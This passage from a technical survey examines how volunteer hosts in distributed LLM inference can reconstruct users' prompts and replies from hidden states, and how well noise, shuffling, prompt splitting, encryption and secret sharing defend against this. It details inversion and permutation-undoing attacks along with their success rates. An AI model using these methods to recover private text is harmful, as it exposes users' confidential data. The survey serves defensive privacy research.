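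In the second approach, the attacker collects pairs of texts and hidden states and trains T5, a model often used for translation, to turn the hidden states back into text. On short prompts from the same dataset as the training examples, T5 reached an F1 of 96.9 and recovered 61 percent of the prompts without an error. On somewhat longer prompts from a different dataset, its F1 fell to 65.8 and it recovered 13 percent without an error.

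Llama-3.3-70B's size did not protect it from the translator, which reached an F1 of 90.8 on long mental-health prompts. Token Basis Selection, which had full access to the parameters, scored 88.3 on a smaller sample. The translator's F1 was only 60.4 on coding prompts, which were unlike its training data. When a prompt contained a database table, the translator filled most of its output with a placeholder for unknown tokens.

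The two methods also fail in different ways. Token Basis Selection scatters wrong tokens, some from other alphabets, through a text that is otherwise nearly complete. The translator writes fluent prose but may leave out whole sentences, especially in the middle or at the end. An attacker with the parameters can check a reconstruction by running it through the model. An attacker without them could check it by sending it back through the chain as a client, but otherwise may not be able to tell that a sentence is missing.

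### When hidden states are missing, or the input is a picture

An attacker might instead lack most of the hidden states. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the meaning of a prompt, rather than its exact wording, from a single hidden state, the one from which the model generates a token. The attack expands this vector of 2,048 numbers into 48 smaller pieces of input for a text-generating model trained on 2.68 million prompts run through Llama 3.2 1B.

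In that setting, the attacker first has to estimate the hidden state from a device's physical emissions. A volunteer host receives hidden states directly, normally one for every position. Still, the design suggests that sending a host hidden states for only a few positions might not hide the conversation's subject.

Images are at risk as well as text. *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) describes an attacker who runs the later part of a model that accepts images. The attacker knows the model's architecture and where it is split, and reconstructs both the picture and the written instruction from the hidden states.

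### The reply

The reply passes through the hosts just as the prompt does, because each token the client picks becomes the next input. The first host in Petals can therefore look up the reply's embeddings as it does the prompt's, and later hosts can use any of the attacks above on the reply.

For a prompt of $n$ tokens and a reply of $m$ tokens, each host receives $n + m - 1$ hidden states, one for every token except the last token of the reply, which the client has no reason to send back.

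The last host can also read the reply by applying the public output head to its own results. If the client always picks the most probable token, the host knows the whole reply, including the last token. If the client samples from the probabilities, the host has only a ranked list of candidates. But the next hidden state it receives depends on which token the client chose, so an operator with the earlier blocks can test the top few candidates against that state. Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating last-layer hidden states as being as sensitive as the text itself, which seems right for the last host in a chain.

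Keeping both ends of the model on the client's computer should make this harder, and *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) tested by how much. In its main experiments, the client ran the first four blocks, the last four blocks and the output head, and a single server ran everything in between. The client had fine-tuned the model on private data, so the attacker knew only the original versions of the client's parts.

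Their simplest attack on the reply, called model completion, ignores the fine-tuning. It runs the server's own output through the original last blocks and output head and reads off the predicted tokens. Gu and colleagues measured success with BLEU, which rates the overlap of short word sequences between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. The recovered replies scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on questions about company finances and around 0.5 on medical questions. The attack recovered almost nothing of the prompts, which makes sense because the model's predictions inside a prompt are only guesses at what the user will write next.

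The full attack uses the hidden states on both sides of the server. It first guesses the reply by model completion and the prompt with a small inversion model trained on 50 example texts. It then refines both guesses by gradient descent until the original version of the client's first blocks would turn them into roughly the hidden states that the server received. This is difficult for long texts, so the attack refines them in patches of 50 tokens and then adjusts the whole text. Across three models and three datasets, scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.996 for prompts and from 0.66 to 0.98 for replies.

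Moving more blocks to the client helped the prompt more than the reply. Gu and colleagues varied the split for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 blocks, on the finance questions:

| Blocks the client runs at each end | BLEU, prompt | BLEU, reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.726 | 0.842 |
| 6 | 0.623 | 0.828 |

With six blocks at each end, the client runs 12 of the 28 blocks, which removes much of the reason for using other people's computers. SwarmLLM has a similar optional mode that keeps both ends of the model local. Its users would probably be less protected than Gu and colleagues' client unless they had also fine-tuned their parts of the model in private, because a host could otherwise use exact copies of those parts.

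### What a host sees without recovering any text

A host can learn the lengths of the prompt and the reply without an attack. The protocol requires it to know how many positions it is processing, which gives the prompt's length in tokens, and it can count the passes that follow to get the reply's length. Encrypting the connections does not hide either length from the host.

The host also sees when a request arrives and how long the client waits between passes. Pauses between messages could show roughly how long the user spends reading and typing, and regular use could reveal working hours or a time zone. If the client connects directly, the host also sees its network address, which usually identifies the internet provider and an approximate location. These are inferences from how such systems communicate, not from experiments on volunteer networks. Anonymous routing could hide the address,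 but the host would still see the length of the text.

Researchers have measured related leaks on ordinary shared servers. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites work in which one user detects from response times that a server has already processed a text that begins the same way as their own. It also cites PromptPeek, an attack that reconstructs other users' prompts from changes in the order of a server's responses. Both attacks depend on the server reusing one user's key-value cache for another. A volunteer host that did this to save computation could let its clients learn about each other's prompts, even if its operator were honest.

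The same paper cites evidence that the key-value cache of a single layer is enough to recover a prompt. During a session, the cache gives a host no new information, because the host computed it from hidden states it already had. After the session, an operator who deletes the hidden states but keeps the cache still has enough to recover the prompt.

A host can also recognise repeated text without inverting the hidden states to recover the words. Two requests that begin with the same words produce the same hidden states up to the first difference, apart from rounding. If a user starts every conversation with the same paragraph of personal instructions, a host could store the hidden states for that paragraph and use them to recognise the user's later sessions, even if the network address changes each time. It could also check for a particular document, such as a leaked memo, by running the document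 through the earlier blocks once and comparing the results. Both methods become less certain if the client adds noise or changes its adapter.

Someone who owns several hosts can learn more. Qu and colleagues expect their attack to be easier when one attacker controls several participants, although they tested only an attacker who controls one. Two hosts in the same chain process the same number of positions within moments of each other, so their owner can often match their records by count and time alone. Otherwise, the owner can run the blocks between the two hosts on the earlier host's output and compare the result with what the later host received.

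Over many sessions, this could build up a profile of a person. In the earlier example, an attacker with a tenth of the hosts had a 27 percent chance of being somewhere in a chain of three. If the client chose new hosts at random each time, the attacker would have about a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one of ten sessions. A single session might contain nothing that identifies the user, but once the attacker has linked it to the others, a signed letter or home address in any of them is enough to identify the user in all of them.

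## Do noise, shuffling or splitting the prompt hide it?

A client cannot stop a host from copying hidden states, but it can try to make the copies less useful. It can add noise to the hidden states, shuffle them or split them among several hosts, all without encryption. Whether these methods are worthwhile depends on how much text a host can still recover, how much worse the model's output becomes and how much longer the user has to wait.

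### Noise and rounding

The client can blur a hidden state by adding to each coordinate a random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Rounding each coordinate to 8 or 4 bits instead of sending all 16 has a similar effect, because nearby values become equal, and the hidden states of different tokens may become equal too. Both methods take almost no time, and rounding also reduces traffic.

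The cost is in the quality of the output, which researchers often measure by perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens. Qu and colleagues used Llama-7B to rate the text generated under each defence, so a higher figure means less natural text.

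On the airline reviews, noise with σ = 0.1 hardly affected their attack, which still recovered 87.66 percent of tokens. Stronger measures did more damage to the text than to the attacker:

| Defence | Token accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 79.5% | 14.2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 78.9% | 10.2 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 28.9% | 28.3 |

Only 4-bit rounding hid the prompt well. The attack then recovered fewer than 1% of names in full, but perplexity rose to almost six times its normal level. The damage at 8 bits is surprising because Petals routinely compresses its hidden states to about that size. Qu and colleagues' rounding was probably cruder than Petals'.

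In these tests, every participant added noise to the hidden states before passing them on, so the errors built up along the chain. A client can rely only on the noise it adds itself, because someone who runs two neighbouring hosts can leave out the noise at the earlier one.

The attacker can tolerate a lot of noise because it only has to pick the nearest candidate from a finite vocabulary. Adding noise of σ = 1 to each of a hidden state's 4,096 coordinates moves it by about 64, the square root of 4,096. But only the part of that movement along the line between two candidates can bring the hidden state closer to the wrong one, and that part is typically about 1. The noise disrupts the host's own blocks more, because they must compute with the whole distorted vector.

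Thomas and colleagues found that noise can make a model useless while leaving the prompt readable to an attacker. They added noise to the input embeddings of Gemma-2-2B-IT and measured how well an attack recovered the prompt using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With σ = 0.1, the model's score on a broad benchmark fell to 5.8 percent of its normal value, yet the attack still scored 0.91. Putting a random vector in front of the prompt did no measurable harm to the model, but the attack scored 0.93.

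The effect of a given σ depends on the size of the hidden states, which grow as they pass through the model. Noise that barely changes a late block's output can overwhelm an early block's. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026) added noise with σ = 0.5 at each of the client's four local blocks of LLaMA-2-7B. Token recovery on airline reviews fell from 88.4 to 17.2 percent, but perplexity rose from 33 to 2,537. With σ = 0.1, perplexity was a tolerable 46, but the attacker still recovered 76.4 percent of the tokens.

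Dong and colleagues tried four practical defences against their own attacks, and none fully prevented inversion. Noise also has a weakness that single-prompt tests do not measure. If a client begins every session with the same instructions and adds fresh noise each time, a host can average the copies, and averaging over 100 sessions reduces the noise to a tenth of its original level.

### Shuffling

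Shuffling keeps every number in the hidden states but changes where it stands. Transformers tolerate this because much of their work consists of sums, and the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the coordinates of a hidden state $h$, and let $W$ be one of the model's parameter matrices. Then

$(hP)(P^{\top}W) = hW$

A host that holds $W$ with its rows in the matching order computes the right result without seeing the original order of $h$. The positions of the prompt can also be shuffled, because the feed-forward network treats each position separately and attention still works if the information about token order moves with the rows.

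Designers turned to shuffling because the nonlinear steps of a model are very slow under encryption. *PermLLM* (2024) describes a system that reveals shuffled values at those steps and encrypts the rest. The system generates a token every three seconds with a model of six billion parameters. Two similar schemes, STIP and Centaur, shuffle the coordinates of each hidden state. All three rely on there being too many possible orders for anyone to try. The 4,096 coordinates of one hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, can be arranged in more than $10^{13{,}000}$ ways.

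The attacker does not have to undo the shuffle, because a hidden state and any shuffled copy of it become identical once their coordinates are sorted. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3). Thomas and colleagues therefore changed one step of their token-matching attack, sorting the coordinates of each candidate's hidden state and of the observed one before comparing them.

Shuffled positions are just as easy to undo. Only one row of the shuffled prompt depends on a single token, because the first token has nothing before it. The attacker tries each vocabulary entry as a one-token text and compares the result with every row to find the first token and its row. The attacker then sets that row aside, looks for the row that fits a two-token text, and continues until no rows are left. When both kinds of shuffling were used together, the attack recovered 97.6 to 99.9 percent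 of 1,000 prompts without error, depending on the model and the layer.

STIP and Centaur also cite a theorem that a randomly projected and shuffled vector has, on average, no more statistical correlation with the original than a projection down to one number. But one number, if precise enough, can be enough to tell 32,000 candidates apart. Thomas and colleagues add that this correlation does not measure whether someone can reconstruct the input, and that the theorem ignores the links between tokens, which their attack uses.

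Combining shuffling with slight noise worked much better than either alone. Even a little noise changes the sort order of similar coordinates. With σ = 0.01, the attack's ROUGE-L fell to 0.07 while the model's benchmark score stayed normal. Thomas and colleagues call this a possible repair for STIP and Centaur, but they warn that resisting their attack does not make the combination secure.

Shuffling the hidden states is unlikely to help on volunteer hosts. A host that runs whole blocks on shuffled states needs the parameters in the same order. If the model is open-weight, the host's operator can compare those parameters with the published ones, work out the permutation and undo it. That leaves only the noise, against which the attack scored 0.93.

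*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) gives another reason not to judge security by the number of possible permutations. It studies KV-Cloak, which protects stored key-value caches by mixing each block of positions with secret matrices and reshuffling its rows each time. The attacker sends a prompt that repeats one token. All rows of the first layer's values are then equal, so shuffling them changes only the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds to one row. For a block of 16 positions, the roughly 21 trillion possible orders produce only 16 distinguishable results. From the differences between these results, the attacker can learn enough about the secret matrices to remove the protection from other users' caches.

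Yi and colleagues attacked KV-Cloak on 3,000 real prompts and recovered all the tokens in each block, then used a language model to restore much of their order. The attack works only if the system uses the same secrets for the attacker's request and the victim's, so renewing them stops it. But KV-Cloak protects caches from people who can read the storage, not from a host that computes the cache itself, so even a repaired version wouldn't change what a volunteer can see. Yi and colleagues found that PermLLM failed in the same way. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also undid shuffling by comparing nearly identical inputs, but they did it to steal a secret model.

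### Splitting the prompt between hosts

Shuffling still gives one host the hidden state of every position. *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each host the hidden states of only some positions. Most of a block treats each position separately, so a host can run those parts on any subset of positions. With three hosts and clusters of two consecutive positions, the first host might get positions 1, 2, 7 and 8, the second 3, 4, 9 and 10, and the third 5, 6, 11 and 12.

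Attention is the exception, because it compares each position's query, another vector computed from the hidden state, with the keys of all earlier positions. Cascade gives this work to separate attention hosts. Each receives the queries of one group of positions and the keys and values of one group. Let $a_t$ be the score of a query against the key at position $t$, let $v_t$ be the value there, and let $S_j$ be group $j$. The attention host computes

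$Z_j = \sum_{t \in S_j} e^{a_t}$ and $o_j = \frac{1}{Z_j} \sum_{t \in S_j} e^{a_t} v_t$

and returns both to the host that holds the query's position. That host combines the results from all groups:

$o = \frac{\sum_j Z_j\, o_j}{\sum_j Z_j}$

Cascade's attention result equals ordinary attention over the whole prompt, so the output is unchanged apart from rounding. It is the only defence here that hides part of the prompt without reducing output quality.

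Its security depends on the gaps between the positions each host sees. In the example, the first host knows tokens 1 and 2, but the next hidden state it sees is at position 7. To match that state, it has to guess tokens 3 to 7 together. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 entries, that could take up to $256{,}000^5$, or about $10^{27}$, trials.

This worst case makes small gaps look safer than they are. Thomas and colleagues' attack needed only about 100 trials per position once a language model had ranked the candidates. At that rate, guessing five predictable tokens at once might take around $100^5$, or ten billion, trials, which a determined attacker could manage. Wider spacing solves this problem, because with eight hosts and clusters of eight tokens, the attacker would have to guess 57 tokens at once.

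A language model might also fill the gaps without any matching. In Thomas and colleagues' blog post on *Cascade*, a version of Gemma trained for this task reconstructed text from the hidden states that one host held after the first block. With eight hosts, its ROUGE-L was 0.467 for single-token clusters and 0.222 for eight-token clusters. Attention hosts can recover more because they receive data from two groups, so Cascade divides the groups further for them. Splitting each group into four lowered their ROUGE-L to 0.238.

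Larger clusters can expose a whole secret to one host, and an average score can easily obscure this. Each host initially receives the embeddings of its own positions and can look up those tokens directly. A cluster of eight tokens can contain a full name, a telephone number or a short password. Each host reads an eighth of the prompt, and the client cannot control which secrets fall within one cluster unless it assigns positions with those secrets in mind.

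The scheme also requires that hosts not pool their shares. Suppose, as before, that one attacker runs a tenth of the available hosts and the client picks eight position hosts at random. The attacker gets at least one of them 57 percent of the time and two or more 19 percent of the time. With two neighbouring groups, the attacker gets runs of 16 tokens, and with all eight it gets the whole prompt. Thomas and colleagues assume that hosts follow the protocol, and they do not claim provable security.

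What Cascade offers in return is speed. The blog post compares it with Puma and MPCFormer, two cryptographic systems, on a 128-token text and BERT-Large, an older and much smaller language model:

| Method | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 0.27 s | – |
| Cascade, 4 groups | 1.57 s | 0.10 GB |
| Cascade, 8 groups | 1.58 s | 0.20 GB |
| Puma | 73.7 s | 27.2 GB |
| MPCFormer | 141.2 s | 32.6 GB |

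With eight groups, Cascade took about six times as long as ordinary inference but was 47 times faster than Puma. The test used 18 machines, although the basic design has 64 attention roles in addition to the eight position hosts, so some machines must have had several roles. If the machines belonged to strangers, this would be safe only if the client assigned the roles carefully.

Delay would be a bigger problem on a volunteer network than it appears from this table. Petals sends hidden states over the internet only when they pass from one host to the next, but Cascade needs a round trip between position hosts and attention hosts in every block. With 80 blocks and a 100-millisecond round trip, that adds eight seconds per token. A model too large for one machine would also need a full set of position hosts for each part of the chain.

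### Training the client to discard information

Random noise damages everything equally. In June 2026, Noorbakhsh and colleagues proposed training the client to remove mainly what identifies the prompt. They express the goal as mutual information. If $x$ is the prompt and $A$ the hidden states that the client sends, then

$I(A; x) = H(x) - H(x \mid A)$

Here $H(x)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the prompt, and $H(x \mid A)$ is the average number still needed after seeing $A$. The mutual information is zero if the hidden states contain no information about the prompt, and equals $H(x)$ if they identify it exactly.

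The client runs the first four blocks, each followed by a small adapter that compresses every hidden state to, for example, 256 numbers and then expands it again. During training, a classifier tries to recover each token from the result. The adapters learn to make the classifier fail while the rest of the model, which is frozen, still predicts the next token well. A setting λ controls how much weight privacy gets relative to prediction.

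On LLaMA-2-7B with 256 numbers and λ = 0.5, the protection reduced the share of tokens that a newly trained classifier recovered from 92.4 to 63.4 percent in airline reviews, from 88.7 to 53.7 percent in medical notes and from 96.7 to 53.8 percent in legal cases. Perplexity rose from 33.7 to 90.1 on the reviews, from 25.9 to 60.1 on the medical notes and from 7.8 to 11.9 on the legal texts. The added delay was 5.6 to 8.4 percent, measured with a small client device and one server.

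Noorbakhsh and colleagues report in their abstract that attack success falls by up to 35 percent. Elsewhere, they use a similar figure for the difference in recovery between common and "sensitive" tokens. They count every token outside a list of 118 frequent words and punctuation marks as sensitive, which includes most ordinary vocabulary. In one airline review, the attacker got the route and distance wrong but still recovered the airline, Air Austral.

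The evaluation let the attacker adapt, which matters a great deal for a defence of this kind. With adapters that only add a correction to the hidden state, the classifier used in training scored about 50 percent, but a new one trained on the protected hidden states scored over 85 percent, so the information was still there. The final design replaces the hidden state instead, and new attackers did only somewhat better than the original classifier. The comparison with other defences is less careful. It lists 50.8 percent on airline reviews as a new attacker's result, but in the main results that is the score of the classifier used in training, and the new attacker scored 63.4 percent.

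A stronger attack would probably recover much more of the prompt. Compressing thousands of numbers into 256 can still leave enough information to identify a token, although Noorbakhsh and colleagues argue that it must lose information. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, and 256 numbers of 16 bits can hold 4,096 bits. None of the three attacks in their main results tries the whole vocabulary at each position. An attacker who knows the adapters, as they assume, could run every candidate through the client's blocks and adapters and look for an exact match, as Thomas and colleagues do. The right token should still stand out unless the adapters make many tokens practically indistinguishable. The reported figures therefore measure resistance to particular attacks and don't establish how much of the prompt remains in the hidden states.

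### Local blocks, trusted hosts and anonymous routes

Running the first blocks on the client's computer prevents the simple embedding lookup, so an operator has to do some computation to recover each prompt. Running more blocks there adds little protection. Without adapters, Noorbakhsh and colleagues' attacker recovered 84.7 percent of tokens in medical notes after four blocks of LLaMA-2-7B and 81.1 percent after 16, half the model.

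Running some of the model's blocks on the client doesn't affect output quality or add network trips, but it takes memory. In Qu and colleagues' main experiment, the client runs 20 of Llama-65B's 80 blocks, so it must hold about 16 billion parameters, or 32 GB in 16-bit format. Few people with that much memory need volunteer servers, since they could run a smaller model entirely on their own machine.

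Choosing trusted hosts does protect the text if the trust is justified. Qu and colleagues recommend it, as did Petals' designers. Every host has to be trustworthy, because even those running late layers can reconstruct the prompt, so shorter chains are safer. Qu and colleagues estimate that six machines with 24 GB of graphics memory each can serve Llama-65B. If each operator has a 1 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance of at least one bad host is 6 percent for six machines and 20 percent for the 22 small ones that BLOOM would need. An honest operator can also expose the text through malware or careless logging.

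Anonymous routing protects the user's identity but leaves the text exposed. In a network such as Tor, the client wraps its traffic in several layers of encryption and sends it through a series of relays, each of which has only its neighbours' addresses. The host sees the last relay's IP address instead of the client's. But the host still receives the hidden states, so it can reconstruct the prompt and read any name or postal address in it. It can also see lengths, timing and repeated instructions.

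The relays do not affect the quality of the output, but each new token must pass through them. If they add 300 milliseconds to each trip through the chain, a reply of 500 tokens takes two and a half minutes longer. A patient user may accept that delay for a prompt that contains nothing personal, but the relays hide almost nothing that matters if the prompt is a medical history with a name at the top.

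## What do encryption, secret sharing and trusted hardware cost?

To protect the medical history itself, the client has to let the hosts do arithmetic on the hidden states without being able to read them. Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing do this with mathematics, while trusted hardware relies on a processor that hides part of its memory from the machine's owner. If their assumptions hold, all three protect the text much better than noise or shuffling does, but they require more resources.

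### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a host add and multiply numbers that it cannot read. The client encrypts $a$ and $b$ with a secret key and sends the ciphertexts $[a]$ and $[b]$. The host can combine them so that

$[a] \oplus [b] = [a + b]$ and $[a] \otimes [b] = [a \times b]$

and only the client can decrypt the results. Most work on language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which calculates approximately and packs many numbers into one ciphertext. In Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, one ciphertext has room for 32,768 numbers, and a single operation applies to all of them.

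Matrix products suit this kind of encryption. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs,

$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j$

and the host of an open-weight model knows every $W_{ij}$. It only has to multiply encrypted numbers by known ones and add the results. Every multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels, 13 in Cachemir, but a whole matrix product needs just one. A ciphertext with no levels left needs bootstrapping, a slow operation that refreshes it without decrypting it.

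The other steps of a block are harder. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, normalisation, which rescales each hidden state, and SiLU, a common activation function, contain exponentials, divisions and square roots:

$\text{softmax}(a)_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad \text{norm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad \text{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$

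CKKS cannot compute these directly, so the host replaces them with polynomials or repeated approximations that stay close to the true function over a chosen interval. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation …*, give a degree that is high enough:

$d \geq h \left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/s}$

Here $h$ is half the length of the interval, $\tau$ is the largest error allowed, and $C$ and $s$ depend on how smooth the function is. By this bound, doubling the interval's length doubles the degree. A higher degree takes more multiplications, which use up levels and lead to more bootstrapping.

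This is worse for language models because a few coordinates of their hidden states are much larger than the rest, and the interval has to cover them. One remedy is to rotate the hidden states, which spreads the large values across coordinates. For example, a suitable rotation turns (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 9.7) into (4.95, −4.55, −4.85, 5.05), nearly halving the largest absolute value. Developers can build many of these rotations into the model's parameters beforehand, so that they add no computation during a request.

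Softmax has a remedy of its own. The host first divides all the scores by a power of two, so that the exponential only has to be accurate over a short interval. It then undoes the division one doubling at a time, using

$\text{softmax}(2a)_i = \frac{\text{softmax}(a)_i^2}{\sum_j \text{softmax}(a)_j^2}$

Each doubling still contains a division. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that nonlinear steps take more than 70 percent of Cachemir's time per token. Their system, Rosetta, splits softmax between two encryption schemes. CKKS computes the exponentials, since it can process all of them together. The division involves only one number, the sum, so Rosetta converts that number to TFHE, which looks up function values in a table. For 1,024 attention scores, softmax took 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone, 57.9 seconds with TFHE for both steps and 22.2 seconds with the combination.

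### How long one token takes

Published times for models of seven or eight billion parameters range from one second to several minutes per token:

| System | Model | Graphics cards | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, later version | Llama, 7 or 8 billion parameters | 8 RTX 5090 | 1 s |
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | 33 s |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 97 s |
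| Rosetta | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 311 s |

The first two rows come from the same team. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) timed one block, multiplied by 32 and left out the step that chooses the token. Their system accepts up to 4,096 tokens of input but encrypts only the last 128, on the assumption that the earlier text isn't sensitive. Processing the prompt took 85 seconds. In later slides, they report 15 seconds for the prompt and one second for each further token. Newer cards alone cannot explain a 33-fold speedup per token, and the slides give no breakdown, so the one-second figure needs confirmation.

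The figures for the A100, a data-centre card, are also uncertain. Rosetta's developers reimplemented Cachemir and measured 8.16 minutes per token on that card, about five times the 1.61 minutes reported in Cachemir's own paper. Rosetta is about 1.6 times as fast as Cachemir by its developers' measurement, but slower than Cachemir by the published one. Both teams added up the times of separate modules instead of timing a complete reply.

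Fan, Chen and colleagues did run all 32 blocks of Llama-3-8B in sequence. Their system, Themis, took 366 seconds to process 128 tokens on one H100, also a data-centre card. *Cerium* (2025) describes a multi-card system that handles a prompt of the same length. Park and colleagues quote its time as 134 seconds on eight B200s, which are a newer generation of card.

In most of these systems, the client decrypts the output and picks the next token. *AR-HE*, the system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), also picks the token under encryption, so the client can go offline until the reply is finished. It takes 544 seconds per token on H100 cards even for GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, and the projected bootstrapping time for Llama-3-8B is 26 minutes per token. Volunteer networks don't need encrypted token selection, because their clients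 pick each token anyway.

*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveys 20 systems that use CKKS and estimates that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. Only a fifth of the systems both run an unmodified standard model and keep the whole prompt encrypted. Encryption need not reduce accuracy much. Rosetta, for example, raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B by only 1.6 percent on average.

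One advantage of homomorphic encryption for a chain of volunteers is that each host could run its blocks on ciphertexts and pass them on with no extra trips across the network. With Cachemir's settings, a ciphertext that has used all its levels would be about 0.9 MB. That is around 100 times the size of an unencrypted Llama-3-8B hidden state, but it would still take less than a tenth of a second to send at 100 Mbit/s.

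Memory is a bigger problem. In the form Cachemir needs, the parameters of Llama-3-8B take up hundreds of gigabytes instead of 16, and the encrypted key-value cache for 1,024 tokens takes another 17 gigabytes. A network meant to pool scarce graphics memory would therefore need more than ten times as much of it. No system in the survey runs a model with more than eight billion parameters. Without encryption, a model of that size fits on one good graphics card, so anyone who owns such a card gets better privacy and much faster replies by running the model at home.

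The client can compute the hard functions itself. In Concrete ML, a software library that Zama's *Inference* documents, the server multiplies encrypted hidden states by the parameter matrices, and the client decrypts the results and does the nonlinear steps. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the client and server exchange about 18 MB per token, which takes 1.4 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. But the data has to cross the network repeatedly within each block.

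Homomorphic encryption prevents the host from reading the hidden states, but it does not ensure that the host computes the right function. The host can still replace the hidden states with an encryption of something else.

### Dividing a number between two servers

Secret sharing hides a number by splitting it into parts that are useless on their own. Suppose the client wants to hide the number 7. It sends 20 to one server and −13 to another. If the model has to multiply the number by 3, each server multiplies its own share:

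$3 \times 20 = 60, \qquad 3 \times (-13) = -39, \qquad 60 - 39 = 21$

The sum is three times 7, although neither server saw the 7. This also works for any matrix $W$ that both servers know, since $W(x_1 + x_2) = Wx_1 + Wx_2$. Real protocols choose the shares at random and calculate modulo a fixed number, typically $2^{64}$, so that one share alone reveals nothing about the secret.

With an open-weight model, then, the servers can compute the largest matrix products without exchanging any data. Attention is different because it multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and all of these depend on the secret text. If $x = x_1 + x_2$ and $y = y_1 + y_2$, then

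$xy = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2$

The first server can compute $x_1y_1$ and the second $x_2y_2$, but each of the other two terms needs a share from both.

The usual solution uses randomness prepared in advance. The servers receive shares of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and of their product $c = ab$. They then reveal $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$ to each other, which is safe because $a$ and $b$ are random and still secret. From these, they can compute shares of the product:

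$xy = c + db + ea + de$

To multiply 7 by 5 with $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, the servers reveal $d = 3$ and $e = 3$ and obtain $8 + 6 + 12 + 9 = 35$. They need fresh random numbers for every multiplication, because reusing them would reveal the differences between the secrets. They must also exchange data for every multiplication, but they can combine the data for many independent multiplications into one message.

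Nonlinear functions are harder still, since neither server can determine from its share whether a number is positive. SIGMA, which Kanav Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, uses function secret sharing. To compute $f(x)$, a helper picks a random mask $r$ and gives each server a key for $f$. The servers reveal $x + r$ to each other, and each evaluates its key at that value. The two results add up to $f(x)$. This takes few exchanges even for complicated functions, but the helper has to prepare new keys for every evaluation and deliver them before the request.

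SIGMA can run Llama-2-7B and has been the standard of comparison since 2024. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, September 2026) presents a protocol that is 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA. The servers do no more work than in ordinary inference, and the client can check the result. The protocol works with Llama-2-70B, for which the client stores 179 MB instead of the model's 140 GB. It is the only cryptographic method covered here that can run a model large enough for people to need volunteers.

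SIGMA was built to hide the model as well as the prompt, whereas Gupta and colleagues deal only with open-weight models. This difference probably accounts for part of the gain.

The protocol stays private even if both servers are malicious, but not if they pool what they receive. On a volunteer network, each server would probably be a chain of hosts. Suppose again that an attacker runs a tenth of the hosts and the client picks two chains of three at random. The attacker has a host in both chains about 7 percent of the time. In most of those cases, the attacker's hosts are close enough in the model to hold matching shares of some hidden state, which reveal the state when added. The risk is lower than the 27 percent for a single unprotected chain, but it rises quickly if the attacker's machines are the fastest available.

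### What internet delay does to many rounds

Within a data centre, a message may take a fraction of a millisecond, so a protocol that needs thousands of exchanges can still be practical. Between homes on different continents, each message takes perhaps 100 milliseconds. A faster graphics card does not shorten this wait, because each server needs the other's message before it can start the next step.

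A protocol that needs ten rounds of communication in each of 80 blocks would need 800 rounds per token. At half a millisecond per round, waiting would add 0.4 seconds to every token. At 100 milliseconds per round, it would add 80 seconds, and a reply of 500 tokens would take more than 11 hours.

Some protocols need many more rounds. BOLT, which combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, uses 10,509 rounds and about 60 GB of traffic for a single inference. At 100 milliseconds per round, the rounds would take 17.5 minutes, and transferring the data at 100 Mbit/s would take another 80 minutes. *CryptoGen* (2026) generates each token 4.4 to 7.6 times as fast as BOLT, mainly because it keeps an encrypted key-value cache instead of reprocessing the whole text. The servers still have to communicate for every token.

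*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) also names communication as a large part of these protocols' overhead. Any speed-up measured on neighbouring machines, including the one over SIGMA, may therefore shrink on the open internet.

Concrete ML's division of work needs fewer rounds, but the round trips still make it slow. A typical block has four groups of matrix products that must run in sequence: the queries, keys and values, then the attention output, then the two stages of the feed-forward network. If the client does all the computation between these groups, a model with 80 blocks needs 320 round trips per token, which take 32 seconds at 100 milliseconds each. Petals crosses the network only once per host.

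### Hardware that hides data from its owner

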